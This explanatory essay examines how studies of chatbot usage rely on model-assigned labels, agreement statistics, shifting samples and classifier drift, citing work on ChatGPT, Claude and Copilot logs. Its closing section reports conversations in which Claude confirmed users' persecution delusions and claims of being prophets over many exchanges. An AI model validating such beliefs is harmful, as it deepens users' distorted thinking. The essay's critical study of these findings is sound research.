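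These participants mainly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. If the effect is real, much of it probably came from conversations that a count of emotional use would leave out. Some participants wrote that, without AI, they had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A recipe request looks trivial in a usage log, but it may have replaced a call to a relative. Only 7.7% of responses, though, mentioned turning to people for help or company that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% described little or no change in their social lives.

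Loneliness fell without a significant change in emotional state, which is also a reason not to use mood as a substitute for other outcomes.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier. If the time itself had caused this, the heaviest users would probably benefit most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found no such pattern for daily use, although people who had had an account for longer did benefit more. This makes it less likely that the correlation is simply an effect of time spent chatting, but it isn't conclusive, because daily use was self-reported and the two trials differed in many ways.

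The trial has weaknesses of its own. Its participants were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and knowing they were in a study of life without AI may have encouraged them to go out more or to report that they had. About 19% of the 14-day participants who completed the final survey had not fully complied. Only 74% of the one-day group completed that survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group. This uneven dropout could bias the result, but it could produce the whole effect only if those who dropped out ended up much less lonely than those who stayed, by about 0.85 standard deviations in both groups.

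Surveys that question the same people more than once can give better evidence of cause than usage logs, though weaker evidence than trials. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, in two waves and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower wellbeing. This is still a correlation, but asking twice helps to show which came first. The survey also asked about loneliness and support from other people, which may never come up in a transcript. In the first wave, people had to name one main purpose for using the app. Many had several, so the researchers asked them to rate each purpose separately in the second wave.

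Trials of this size are much worse than logs at detecting rare outcomes. If stopping or starting chatbot use seriously harmed one person in 1,000, a trial with 625 participants would more likely than not include nobody who was harmed. A log of a million conversations could contain hundreds of such cases, but to identify them, researchers would need a classifier that could recognise them and a way to find out what happened next.

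## Values and topics labelled by the model itself

Most percentages in usage studies depend on labels that a language model assigned. They depend on the model most when it also creates the labels. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude to name the values that Claude expressed to users. The most common was "helpfulness", which appeared in 23.4% of the conversations they analysed.

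### How Claude extracted Claude's values

The study started with 700,000 conversations held on Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans from 18 to 25 February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku first removed those that called for little judgement. It would drop a question about the capital of France but keep a request to plan two weeks in Italy. That left 308,210 conversations, or 44%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each transcript and listed the values that the assistant expressed or demonstrated, in one to four words each. Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply. They therefore prompted the model to look beyond explicit statements, for places where the assistant endorses the user's values, adds considerations of its own or redirects a request.

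One example comes from WildChat, where the assistant is a GPT model. A user asked for a shorter title for an online listing of artificial cakes, and the assistant wrote one. Claude labelled the values in the response as helpfulness, efficiency, clarity and practical competence. It chose helpfulness because the assistant had directly helped with the title.

In the full sample, Claude identified 3,307 different values in Claude's responses, with an average of four mentions per conversation, and only 1.4% of conversations had none. For users, it listed only explicitly stated values, a limit Huang and colleagues set to protect privacy. It identified 2,483 of these, and 54.9% of conversations had none. Claude looks much more "values-laden" than its users partly because the two prompts had different rules.

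The researchers grouped Claude's values much as Clio groups conversations. They sorted the 3,307 values into 266 clusters, then merged those into 26 and finally five: practical (31.4% of all mentions), epistemic (about knowledge and reasoning, 22.2%), social (21.4%), protective (13.9%) and personal (11.1%). They chose the number five in advance, so the study can't show that Claude's values naturally form five groups. They also rewrote cluster names that they found unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

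### What "helpfulness is common" shows

The 23.4% measures how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the label "helpfulness". Claude may also have been helpful in the other 76.6% of conversations, because similar labels such as "user enablement" and "technical competence" are counted separately. Nor does the label show that anyone was helped. In the cake example, it means roughly that the assistant did what the user asked. Similarly, a reply could be labelled "accuracy" for its careful tone and citations and still be wrong.

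Names of values are also mostly words of praise. In another WildChat example, a user asked for proof that currency trading is forbidden in Islam. The assistant declined to take a position, summarised both sides and recommended asking a scholar, then declined again when the user insisted. Claude labelled the assistant's values as epistemic humility, religious respect, neutrality and deference to expertise. A less sympathetic reader might have written "evasiveness". Given a separate prompt to classify how the assistant had responded to the user's values, Claude chose "neutral acknowledgment". That label is arguably wrong, because under the prompt's rules, declining to answer at any point counts as strong resistance.

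Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpful behaviour, because its training emphasises helpfulness. They add that Claude may understand the principles behind its own replies better than another judge would.

The possible bias matters most for one of Huang and colleagues' conclusions. They found that many of the extracted values fit Anthropic's aim of training Claude to be helpful, harmless and honest, which they say helps to establish that Claude generally behaves as intended. But a model trained on those principles chose the words for the values, so the fit could come from Claude's behaviour, from the labelling model's vocabulary, or from both.

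The labels appear to depend on the conversations. "Helpfulness" appeared in 24.0% of conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 10.5% of those with Claude 3 Opus. A fixed tendency in the extracting model would have affected both figures, so it can't explain the gap by itself. Differences in use explain some of the gap, since people used Opus heavily for academic papers and fiction. Within software development, "helpfulness" was more common for Opus, at 17.5% against 9.0% in the main sample.

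Comparisons between tasks are more informative than the overall percentages for the same reason. Huang and colleagues measured how far each combination of a value and a task exceeded what chance would produce:

r = (O − E) / √[E × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)]

Here O is the observed number of cases, E is the number expected if value and task were unrelated, and p₁ and p₂ are the overall shares of the value and the task. Suppose a value appears in 1% of 100,000 conversations and a task in 2%. If the two were unrelated, we would expect them to occur together in 20 conversations. If they occur together in 120, r is about 22.7, far above the study's significance threshold of 4.33, but the value still appears in only 6% of conversations about that task.

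On this measure, "historical accuracy" scored 24.55 for controversial historical events, and "healthy boundaries" was strongly associated with relationship advice. These comparisons would still hold if the extracting model overused a word equally in every task. But the model's input also includes the topic of each conversation, and most people could guess "historical accuracy" from the topic alone. Researchers could test whether the topic explains the labels by giving the model only the user's question. If it predicted the same values, the labels would be weak evidence of how Claude had answered.

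The extraction prompt probably produces some of the results. Claude expressed the same value as the user in about 20% of supportive conversations where the user had stated one, and in 1.2% of those where it strongly resisted. Huang and colleagues call this mirroring. The prompt's first instruction is to look for places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps to achieve them. So when a user asks for efficiency and gets a short answer, that will tend to be counted as mirroring under this instruction.

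### A human check on 80 conversations

Six reviewers checked the values extracted from 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The values matched human judgement in 79 of them (98.8%).

This test was fairly easy to pass, because accepting a sensible list is much easier than writing the same one independently. The reviewers saw Claude's list and its reasoning, then judged whether the list covered the values they would have thought of and whether Claude had read too much or too little into the conversation. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they did not test whether reviewers agreed with each other.

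The 98.8% approval rate also doesn't show which values matter most to Claude. Huang and colleagues wrote a second prompt that counted only values the assistant stated outright and ignored ordinary politeness and professionalism. For the cake title, this prompt returned "none". Over the whole sample, "intellectual honesty" was prominent, at just 2.6%. Reviewers approved 98.8% of these labels too. Each list is accurate for the values it counts, so whether Claude appears to value service or honesty depends on which values the researchers chose to count.

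The reviewers also found that it can be unclear whether Claude itself expresses the values in text it writes for a user, and percentages can't resolve this. For example, if a user asks Claude to write a prayer, the prayer expresses religious devotion, but it is debatable whether Claude does.

### Clio's test on artificial conversations

Researchers can test topic labels on conversations whose topics they already know. To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial transcripts in several languages. They started from broad categories, divided each one into narrower ones, and generated transcripts to fit those. Clio then had to build clusters from the transcripts and place them in the correct broad categories. It scored 94%, compared with 5% for random guessing.

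A serious fault in the summaries, the clustering or the naming would have lowered Clio's score, so the test is good evidence that the steps work together. It is weak evidence about how real conversations divide into topics, because each artificial transcript has a correct category only because somebody chose it beforehand. Daniel, the nurse in the earlier example, discussed a job application, then his sister, then made small talk, all in one evening, so his conversation has no single correct topic for Clio to recover.

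A method that puts each conversation in one cluster would lose information even if every label were correct by the test's standard. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 real conversations have one topic and 400 have two. Together they contain 1,400 topics, but the method can count only 1,000, so it misses 29% of them.

The test also can't show that the categories are right. If the designers had merged health with cooking in their original list, Clio could still have scored 94% by doing the same. A harder test would include transcripts that cover several topics and some that fit none of the categories.

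### Random errors, bias and missing categories

Labels can fail in three ways, and each affects published figures differently. Suppose a taxonomy has only two categories, advice and information, and 1,000 conversations divide evenly between them.

| Problem | Labelled advice | Labelled information | Agreement with careful human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 100% |
| Random error: 50 conversations mislabelled in each direction | 500 | 500 | 90% |
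| Bias: 100 information conversations labelled advice | 600 | 400 | 90% |
| Missing category: 150 conversations are about religious practice | 500 | 500 | 100% |

Random labelling errors lower the agreement rate but may leave the totals unchanged. They don't always cancel out, because a rare category gains more items by mistake than it loses, as the false alarms in OpenAI's suicide estimate showed. Agreement can be 90% whether the errors are random or come from a bias that shifts the totals, so a reader also needs to know which categories the model confused and in which direction.

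A high agreement score does not show that the list of categories is complete, because the people checking the labels use the same list as the model. If the list has no category for religion, they too must file a question about fasting under advice or information. Checkers who follow the definitions carefully will agree with the model every time, and nobody will learn that 15% of the conversations were about religion.

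Human tests can still give some warning of flaws in a list of categories. Many messages may end up in "other", if the list has that category, or people may disagree because two categories overlap. Chatterji and colleagues had two people match 100 messages to 332 work activities, and their agreement was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37 (0.27 in another passage of the paper). A request for a short story could count as developing artistic content or as writing material for artistic purposes, and better training would hardly help labellers choose between them.

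### Agreement from one label to the next

Agreement depends heavily on the label, so a single accuracy figure for "AI classification" would be misleading. The table compares Chatterji and colleagues' tests on ChatGPT, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's four-country ChatGPT study, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson's (2026) study of about 12,000 Bing Copilot users.

| Data labelled | Label | Kappa, model and people | Kappa, between people |
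|---|---|---|---|
| 149 public messages (OpenAI's test) | Related to work | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Same messages | Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Same messages | Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Same messages | Interaction quality | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 194 conversations from four countries | Work, coursework or personal | 0.82 | Only one person labelled |
| Same conversations | Asking, Doing or Expressing | 0.55 | Only one person labelled |
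| Copilot and WildChat study | Task completion | 0.29 and 0.12, for two people | 0.25 |

The labels for work are the most reliable. Those that require a judgement about success or satisfaction are close to chance, even between people.

In OpenAI's topic test, the model chose Self-Expression, Technical Help and Seeking Information less often than people did, and Practical Guidance more often. This is evidence of bias, which the kappa of 0.56 doesn't show.

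Apart from its small size, the test had two weaknesses. The human labellers also read a one-sentence, model-written summary of the earlier conversation, so a misleading summary could have pushed them towards the model's answer. And the messages came from WildChat, which Hicke and Tomlinson found to be unlike typical chatbot use, with too many highly active users and many templated prompts that look software-generated. Agreement might be higher or lower on ordinary ChatGPT messages.

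The interaction quality classifier estimates from a user's next message whether they were satisfied. Its kappa was only 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.27. Chatterji and colleagues kept it, arguing that satisfaction is hard to infer from text. They also compared its labels with about 60,000 cases in which users had rated a reply. After a thumbs-up, the classifier labelled the next message good 9.5 times as often as bad, while after a thumbs-down it used the two labels about equally often.

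Thumbs-ups made up 86% of the ratings. In 100 rated replies, excluding unclear cases, about eight "bad" labels would follow the 86 thumbs-ups and seven would follow the 14 thumbs-downs. More than half of the "bad" labels would therefore follow a reply the user liked. The classifier can't measure the share of interactions that went badly, but it might still help to compare two large groups of messages, since "bad" is about five times as likely after a thumbs-down as after a thumbs-up.

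The low agreement in Hicke and Tomlinson's study concerns only whether the chatbot completed the user's task. For intent and subject, they cite kappas of 0.57 and 0.70 from a 2024 study by Wan and colleagues, which used similar prompts but with GPT-4 rather than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Those figures are therefore only indirect evidence about Hicke and Tomlinson's labels.

When labelling completion, the model matched one person on 52% of the test conversations and the other on 39%. The test deliberately included a higher share of rare labels than ordinary traffic. After reweighting for this, Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that the two people would agree with the model on 72% and 81% of conversations. The same classifier scores higher because most real conversations get the easy label.

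Reading the conversations showed that many the model had labelled as incomplete contained no task, such as one in which the user wrote only "Hi". The prompt offered three labels (not completed, partially completed and completed) and none for a conversation without a task. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore treat the label as a rough measure of how concrete a request was. They found that frequent Copilot users complete more tasks, but this may be partly because these users make more concrete requests.

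**Expressing.** In the four-country study, the classifier found 78% of the conversations that a human reader called Expressing. But its precision was 0.35, so about two thirds of the conversations it put there belonged elsewhere according to the reader. By the end of the study, roughly a fifth of conversations had the label. If the test's error rates applied, the true share would be about

0.20 × 0.35 / 0.78 ≈ 9%

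Roy Chowdhury and Garimella accordingly call the published shares upper bounds.

The errors also affect their finding that Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points within users. If the true share ended at 9%, it can't have risen by more than 9 points, and the classifier would have detected only about 7 of those. Roughly half of the measured rise would then come from conversations that the reader would have called Asking or Doing. This estimate is rough because it applies one small test to a different average. Something did increase, though, and their reading of 400 conversations suggests it was people describing a worry or a relationship and then asking for help with it. People rarely just expressed a feeling, but the classifier could assign only one main label to conversations that were both.

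### Other models, other prompts and coding from scratch

The most direct test for self-preference is to have another company's model label the same conversations. If it found "helpfulness" half as often as Claude did, that would show that the 23.4% depends on which model does the labelling. Similar results would be less conclusive, because rival assistants are also trained to be helpful. Anthropic could use public or donated conversations to avoid sending private chats to a competitor.

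Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used models from three companies to cluster topics, partly so that no model would grade its own labels. A Google model produced the embeddings, an OpenAI model drafted the cluster names, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the names before the researchers reviewed the results. This reduces the risk of self-preference, but they didn't measure how large it was, because they did not have each model label everything separately and compare the answers.

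Their clustering was a better test of OpenAI's taxonomy. In the same donated conversations, it found religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan and questions about earning money online in India and Pakistan. OpenAI's list has no category for either. Even when the model applies the list's Practical Guidance topic accurately, that topic can include both a question about symptoms and one about religious practice.

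Varying the prompt is an easier way to test the model's labels. Huang and colleagues' results contain an accidental example, because they asked Claude about users' values in two ways. The prompt for listing those values accepted only what people stated explicitly, and Claude found values in 45.1% of conversations. The prompt about the assistant's response also covered values that users "strongly imply", and Claude found values in 64.3% of the same conversations. The 19-point difference comes from the definition. A deliberate test would keep the definition constant and change only the wording, the order of the instructions or the examples. Any change in the result would then show how sensitive it was to the prompt.

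The slowest check is for people to read conversations and develop their own categories without starting from a list. Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran (2025) did this in *Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions*, using 1,193 public conversations from WildChat and ShareGPT, a collection of chats that users had shared. They identified 57 types of request, grouped into 14 strategies and six broad modes. One mode covers messages about the conversation itself, such as those giving the chatbot a persona or correcting its last answer. A list of subjects like OpenAI's would spread those messages across programming, writing and all its other subjects.

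Shelby and colleagues argue that taxonomies a model derives from one set of logs are brittle and can miss behaviour that takes interpretation to notice. Their own categories describe what users ask the system to do, so a list of topics or values can differ from them without being wrong. Hand coding also misses rare uses. A use that occurs in one conversation in 1,000 has about a 30% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,193, whereas a million conversations analysed with Clio would include about 1,000 examples.

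### Do people do any better?

The main defence of model labels is that people disagree too. When labelling topics, people agreed with each other less (0.47) than the model agreed with their most common label (0.56). If the model does at least as well as a person, it seems unfair to reject its labels for being imperfect.

The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the majority view of three people is more reliable than one person's view. Suppose that two categories are equally common, and that each person and the model are right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 68% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.36. The model agrees with the majority of three people on about 74%, which gives a kappa of 0.48, even though it is no more accurate than any one of them.

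Chatterji and colleagues also report Fleiss' kappa, a fairer comparison that measures agreement within a whole group. It was 0.46 for the human labellers alone and 0.48 with the model added. So the defence is largely right about topics, because the model's labels match people's about as well as people's labels match each other, and the model can label a million messages without anyone reading them.

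But human labellers on a team make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a single model with a single prompt tends to repeat the same ones. A larger sample reduces random error but not these repeated mistakes. In the example with two categories, a model that labels a fifth of information requests as advice would produce a figure of 60% advice whether the sample held 1,000 conversations or ten million.

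## Comparing snapshots taken at different times

A classifier that makes the same mistakes every month can still show whether a kind of use is becoming more common. Chatterji and colleagues used the same prompts and models throughout their study period, May 2024 to June 2025, so a change of classifier can't explain the trends they report. One of the largest is in work-related use, which fell from 47% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2024 to 27% a year later.

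### Why work's share of ChatGPT messages fell

Work messages became a smaller share of the total while their number more than tripled:

| Messages a day | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Other | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8.0 times |
| Total | 451 million | 2,627 million | 5.8 times |

Use of ChatGPT at work grew, but its share fell because other uses grew faster. The percentages alone could suggest that people were giving up ChatGPT at work. Both columns are averages for the seven days ending on 26 June, so the time of year is unlikely to explain the difference.

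The share of work messages could have fallen because new users were less interested in using ChatGPT for work, or because existing users changed what they did. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they first used ChatGPT. Later groups sent a smaller share of work messages, but the share also fell within each group. The trend for people who had joined by the end of June 2024 stayed very close to the trend for everyone. Later arrivals can't have affected the trend for those earlier users, so they conclude that the fall came mainly from changing use within groups.

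Suppose, for illustration, that by June 2025 the earlier users sent 40% of all messages, and that 70% of their messages were unrelated to work, compared with 75% of newer users' messages. Together, the two groups would produce the observed 73%. Without the newer users, the non-work share would still have risen from 53% to 70%, which is 17 of the 20 percentage points.

However, a group's average can change even if everyone in it keeps using ChatGPT for the same things. Suppose Ana and Ben both joined in 2023. Ana sends 10 messages a day, all for work, and Ben sends 10, none for work. A year later, Ana still sends 10 and Ben sends 40, so work's share of their messages has fallen from 50% to 20%. The share would also fall if Ana's employer bought a business plan and she moved her work there, because the study covers only consumer plans. The comparison is good evidence that newcomers were not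 the main cause, but it doesn't show that the typical user turned from work to personal matters.

Chatterji and colleagues also left out logged-out users for the whole period. People have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in since April 2024, but the researchers' data include those messages only from March 2025. Adding them partway through could have made topics appear to shift only because more users were being counted.

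New features can still distort a comparison between two dates. Messages about images and other media rose from 2% to just over 7% of use in a year, with a large spike in April 2025 after OpenAI released new image-generation tools. Comparing March with April would have overstated the growth, and comparing April with June would have suggested that interest was fading.

### Why flagged conversations rose on Claude

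Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They report that the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

The trend comes from conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs up or thumbs down, because Anthropic keeps standard Claude.ai data for only a limited time. Sharma and colleagues graded all of these conversations with the same prompts. This rules out a change of classifier as the cause of the trend, but not a change in who gives feedback or why.

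All six topics with the highest rates of disempowerment potential also became more common, which by itself would raise the overall rate. But the rates rose within those topics too, so the change in the mix of topics can't fully explain the increase.

Signs that users were vulnerable, for example because of a crisis or isolation, also became more common. Sharma and colleagues consider three possible reasons:

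- More users were in difficulty. They think this unlikely, because they would not expect vulnerability in the population to follow a clear trend.
- Users had become more comfortable telling Claude about their difficulties.
- Vulnerable users made up more of the people giving feedback.

The mix of feedback could change simply because the model got better at ordinary tasks. If Claude makes fewer basic mistakes, people submit fewer complaints about them, and conversations with disempowerment potential become a larger share of the remaining feedback. About 20% of the ratings were negative over the whole period, so suppose 1,000 ratings include 200 complaints about mistakes and, separately, 50 conversations with disempowerment potential. If every complaint disappeared, those 50 would rise from 5% of the total to 6.25%. Fewer complaints could therefore raise the rate by about a quarter at most,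 and a larger increase would need another cause.

The rise also coincided with the release of two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues note that it happened over several months, and that they would expect a sudden jump if the release alone had caused it. However, the change could also have looked gradual because some users were slow to switch models. New models may also have attracted different users, and people may have confided more as they got used to Claude. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any single cause.

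Signs that disempowerment had actually occurred showed a different pattern, becoming more common in the summer of 2025 and then less common towards the end of the period.

Giving older and newer models the same conversations, as Anthropic did in its sycophancy tests, would isolate the model's contribution.

### Splitting a change into two parts

Suppose a chatbot has two groups of users. Some ask mostly practical questions, and 2% of their conversations get flagged. The others ask mostly about personal problems, and 10% of theirs do. At first, the practical group accounts for 80% of conversations. A year later, each group accounts for half. The overall rates are

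0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.0%

The rate has risen by two thirds entirely because the mix of groups has changed. The chatbot's behaviour within each group is the same as before.

Usually the mix and the rates both change. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method in 1955 for splitting such a change into two parts:

composition part = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × (r₀ + r₁) / 2

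within-group part = Σ (r₁ − r₀) × (s₀ + s₁) / 2

Here s₀ and s₁ are a group's share of conversations at the start and end, r₀ and r₁ are its flag rates at those times, and Σ means adding up over all groups. The two parts always add up to the total change.

In the example, the composition part is 2.4 points and the within-group part is zero. Now suppose the flag rates also rise, from 2% to 3% in the practical group and from 10% to 12% in the personal group. The overall rate ends at 7.5%, a rise of 3.9 points:

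| Group | Composition part | Within-group part |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | −0.3 × 2.5 = −0.75 | 1 × 0.65 = 0.65 |
| Personal | 0.3 × 11 = 3.30 | 2 × 0.35 = 0.70 |
| Total | 2.55 points | 1.35 points |

About two thirds of the 3.9-point rise comes from changes in the mix of users. Attributing the whole rise to the chatbot would overstate its contribution nearly threefold.

The result depends on how the analyst groups the conversations. If both kinds of user discussed the same topics in the same proportions, grouping by topic would show no change in composition, and the analyst would count the whole rise as within-group. Sharma and colleagues faced this problem because they could sort conversations by topic but could not separate a change in users from a change in what users were willing to disclose. Even a correctly measured within-group rise may not come from a change in the model, since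 people in a group may start asking harder or more personal questions.

Sometimes a few automated programs change the mix of conversations in a dataset. Most of the templated prompts that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat arrived in huge spikes after September 2024. Conversations that share a long opening template with at least 99 others make up 39% of the collection. A single template, which gives the chatbot a persona for group chats on a gaming platform, accounts for over 6%. Anyone who compared a month before the spikes with a month during them might wrongly conclude that role play had become more popular with the public.

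### What changed between editions of the Economic Index

Anthropic's Economic Index invites comparison because each edition reports some of the same percentages. But Anthropic has changed much of what lies behind them:

| Edition | Data from | Products covered | New in that edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March 2025 | Early 2025 | Claude.ai | Work tasks and styles of interaction |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | Claude.ai and the API | Business use, countries and US states |
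| January 2026 | November 2025 | Claude.ai and the API | Purpose, success, autonomy, skill and task complexity |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | Claude.ai and the API | Comparison of new and experienced users |
| June 2026 | Spring 2026 | Chat with Cowork, Claude Code and the API | Continuous sampling, types of output and a survey |

The models changed as well. Anthropic reports that the November sample came mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, in its March edition, that the February sample coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still uses the list of work tasks, but in June it added a classifier that sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 categories, such as recipes, emails and apps.

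Until June, each edition used a seven-day sample. In a sample of a million conversations, a category with a 24% share has a margin of error under 0.1 percentage points. A one-point difference between editions is therefore probably a real difference between the two weeks, but the weeks may not be typical of their seasons. Continuous sampling showed that tax-related conversations were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Comparing a week in mid-April with a week in May would seem to show a collapse in demand for tax help.

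Differences in calculation, like the one between the January edition's two figures for computing tasks, can also look like trends.

The snapshots strongly support the finding that coding is Claude's main use. Appel and colleagues report that computing tasks fell from a peak of 40% of Claude.ai conversations in March 2025 to 34% in November, but were still more than twice as common as any other category. The decline is probably real for Claude.ai, though some of that work has moved to the API.

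The ten most common tasks accounted for 21% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025, 23% in August and 24% in November. In February 2026, Anthropic found that their share had fallen, so the steady narrowing of use suggested by the first three figures had not continued.

In a *directive* conversation, someone gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. The share of Claude.ai conversations that were directive rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August, then fell to 32% in November. Appel and colleagues conclude that the underlying trend is still towards automation, but that the August figure made it look faster than it was. That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Automated use, a broader measure that includes directive conversations, rose from 41% in January to 45% in November, but it had fallen four points since August. Appel and colleagues suggest that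 new features, such as file creation and persistent memory, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

Educational tasks rose from 9% of Claude.ai conversations in January 2025 to 15% in November. The share labelled as coursework, a separate measure based on a conversation's purpose, then fell from 19% to 12% by February 2026, PPC Land reports. School holidays explain part of the fall, since the share dropped by 12 points in countries where students were on break and by 5 points where they weren't. The 5-point drop could have happened without students losing interest, because many casual users were joining at the time, some of them after a Super Bowl advertising campaign. If the number of coursework conversations stayed level while total traffic grew by 36%, their share would fall from 19% to 14%.

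Between August and November 2025, Claude use per person became more even across US states. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when use is equal everywhere, fell from 0.37 to 0.32. Appel and colleagues estimate that states could reach equal use in two to five years if this trend continued, roughly ten times as fast as earlier technologies spread. They acknowledge that the estimate is very uncertain because it is based on three months of change. Two snapshots can show that states moved closer together, but not that they will keep doing so at the same rate.

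The average wage attached to tasks on Claude.ai also fell slightly, from $49.30 an hour in January 2025 to $47.90 in February 2026, according to PPC Land. This wage is what workers who normally do those tasks are paid, so the fall reflects a change in what people ask Claude to do, not in anyone's earnings.

### When the same label means something different

Concept drift is a change over time in what a label covers. It can happen because a company replaces its classifier or rewrites a definition, or because the world changes while the definition stays the same.

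The "directive" label, for example, can cover much more work in 2026 than it did in 2025. In early 2025, most use of Claude was conversational, and a typical directive request might have been to translate a document. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude could work alone for hours in Claude Code and Cowork. A request to build and test an app can now count as one directive conversation, just as the translation did. If the directive share were 32% in both years, a reader might think that people were delegating no more than before, even though each conversation involved much more work.

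The directive share can also change because the mix of users changes. If more translators start using Claude, the share may rise because translators tend to hand over whole documents, but the label still applies to the same kind of request. An analyst could correct for this by giving translators the same weight in both years. Reweighting would not help with the app, because the label would cover much larger jobs even if the mix of users were identical in both years.

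Because of the drift in "directive", the Index needs to measure task length alongside it. The Index already estimates how long each task would take a person working alone, so it could report directive conversations separately for tasks of a few minutes, an hour and a day. This would show whether people were delegating larger jobs.

### Relabelling old conversations

When the classifier has changed, the best remedy is to run the new one on the old conversations. Suppose an old classifier flagged 3% of January's conversations as flattery and a new one flags 6% of December's, so the published rate has doubled. If the new classifier flags 5% of January's conversations, two of the three percentage points of increase came from the change of classifier, and only one came from a rise in flattery.

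This requires keeping the old conversations, which conflicts with deleting private data promptly. Sharma and colleagues could grade a year of conversations with one set of prompts only because Anthropic keeps feedback for longer, so their sample was limited to people who chose to give it. A company could keep a smaller set of conversations that users had donated, and relabel it whenever the classifier changed. This would reveal changes in the classifier even if the donors were unlike other users, though the size of the change might differ in ordinary traffic.

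If the January conversations no longer exist, the company can run both classifiers side by side for a while. Suppose the old one flags 4% of December's conversations and the new one flags 6%. Multiplying January's 3% by the ratio of 1.5 gives 4.5%, and adding the difference of two points gives 5%. This comparison can't show which adjustment is right, but under either one, at least half of the apparent rise from 3% to 6% came from the new classifier. Comparing the classifiers topic by topic would make the adjustment more reliable if they disagree more about some topics than others.

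### Following the same users

None of these corrections shows whether individual people have changed. Researchers have to follow the same users over time to find that out, as Hicke and Tomlinson did with users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*. They studied people who first appeared in the data between April and September 2024, after at least three months without a conversation.

The first of the study's two samples was a series of daily snapshots, each containing about 1,000 Copilot conversations. Over time, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% of conversations to 49.2%, while requests to generate text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Messages also became longer and more complex. These changes could mean that people were learning to use Copilot for harder tasks, but they don't establish it.

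The second sample contained the full histories of 11,905 users, with about 250 people for each number of active days up to 49 and another 250 with more than 49. Heavy users are rare, and sampling this way included enough of them to study. Hicke and Tomlinson divided each person's active days into four equal parts and compared the first part with the last.

Individual users had changed very little. Their sentences became 6% to 10% longer, and the share of tasks that the classifier labelled as completed rose by 0% to 2%. The corresponding changes in the daily samples were about three times as large. The average number of messages per conversation rose in the daily samples but fell among people who were active on 11 to 25 days. The variety of tasks and subjects that individual users brought to Copilot also fell, by about 10% to 30%.

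Light and heavy users differed from each other about ten times as much as individual users changed over time. Heavy users already wrote more complex messages and brought more professional tasks in their early conversations. Comparing beginners with regular users at a single date would therefore overstate how much people learn, because much of the difference comes from who becomes a regular user. This is also a reason for caution about the Economic Index's finding that long-term Claude users succeed more often.

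Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that newcomers with different habits drove the trends in the daily samples. As a check, they looked at people active on only one to four days and found that those who joined later differed from those who joined earlier, in line with the overall trends.

Two features of the data could exaggerate this result. At the start of April, everyone in the daily sample was new or returning after a long gap. By September, the sample also included regular users who had joined over the previous months, so the average message would have become more complex even if each month's newcomers were alike. Also, someone who joined in the last days of September could not have been active on more than four days, so the later groups of light users may include some future heavy users, who write more complex messages from the start.

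Averages across users can also hide change. If half of the users doubled their requests for text and the other half stopped making them, the average could stay the same. Hicke and Tomlinson acknowledge this limitation and note that their results come from one product over a limited period.

Their conclusion differs from that of Chatterji and colleagues, who attributed the fall in ChatGPT's work share mainly to changes within groups of existing users. Both conclusions could be right, because the products differ, the ChatGPT data cover a year instead of six months, and a group's mix of messages can change without much change in any individual, as in the example of Ana and Ben. People may also change more over longer periods, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study of donated ChatGPT histories suggests.

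## When no cluster appears for a harmful pattern

Following the same people for longer doesn't help if the analysis never records the relevant behaviour. In its June 2025 study of emotional-support conversations, Anthropic did not report any group of users whose delusions Claude had encouraged, but it had not looked for one. It called the "absence of clear negative spirals" reassuring, and readers could easily assume that this covered delusions.

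In December 2025, Sharma and colleagues sampled the same product to check whether Claude's replies might distort users' beliefs, and found conversations in which they did. In one cluster, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were secretly persecuting them. It treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more. In another, it agreed that users were prophets, gods or chosen ones. Across the reality-distortion clusters, users rarely tested such beliefs, and the distortion usually grew as the conversation went on.

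The later study can't prove that the same thing was happening in April 2025, when Anthropic collected the earlier sample, because most of the December conversations used a newer model. But severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of the December conversations. Even at a tenth of that rate, the 4.46 million conversations from April would have included about 340 such cases, and the earlier study had no label for counting them.

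### What 19 people's chat logs show

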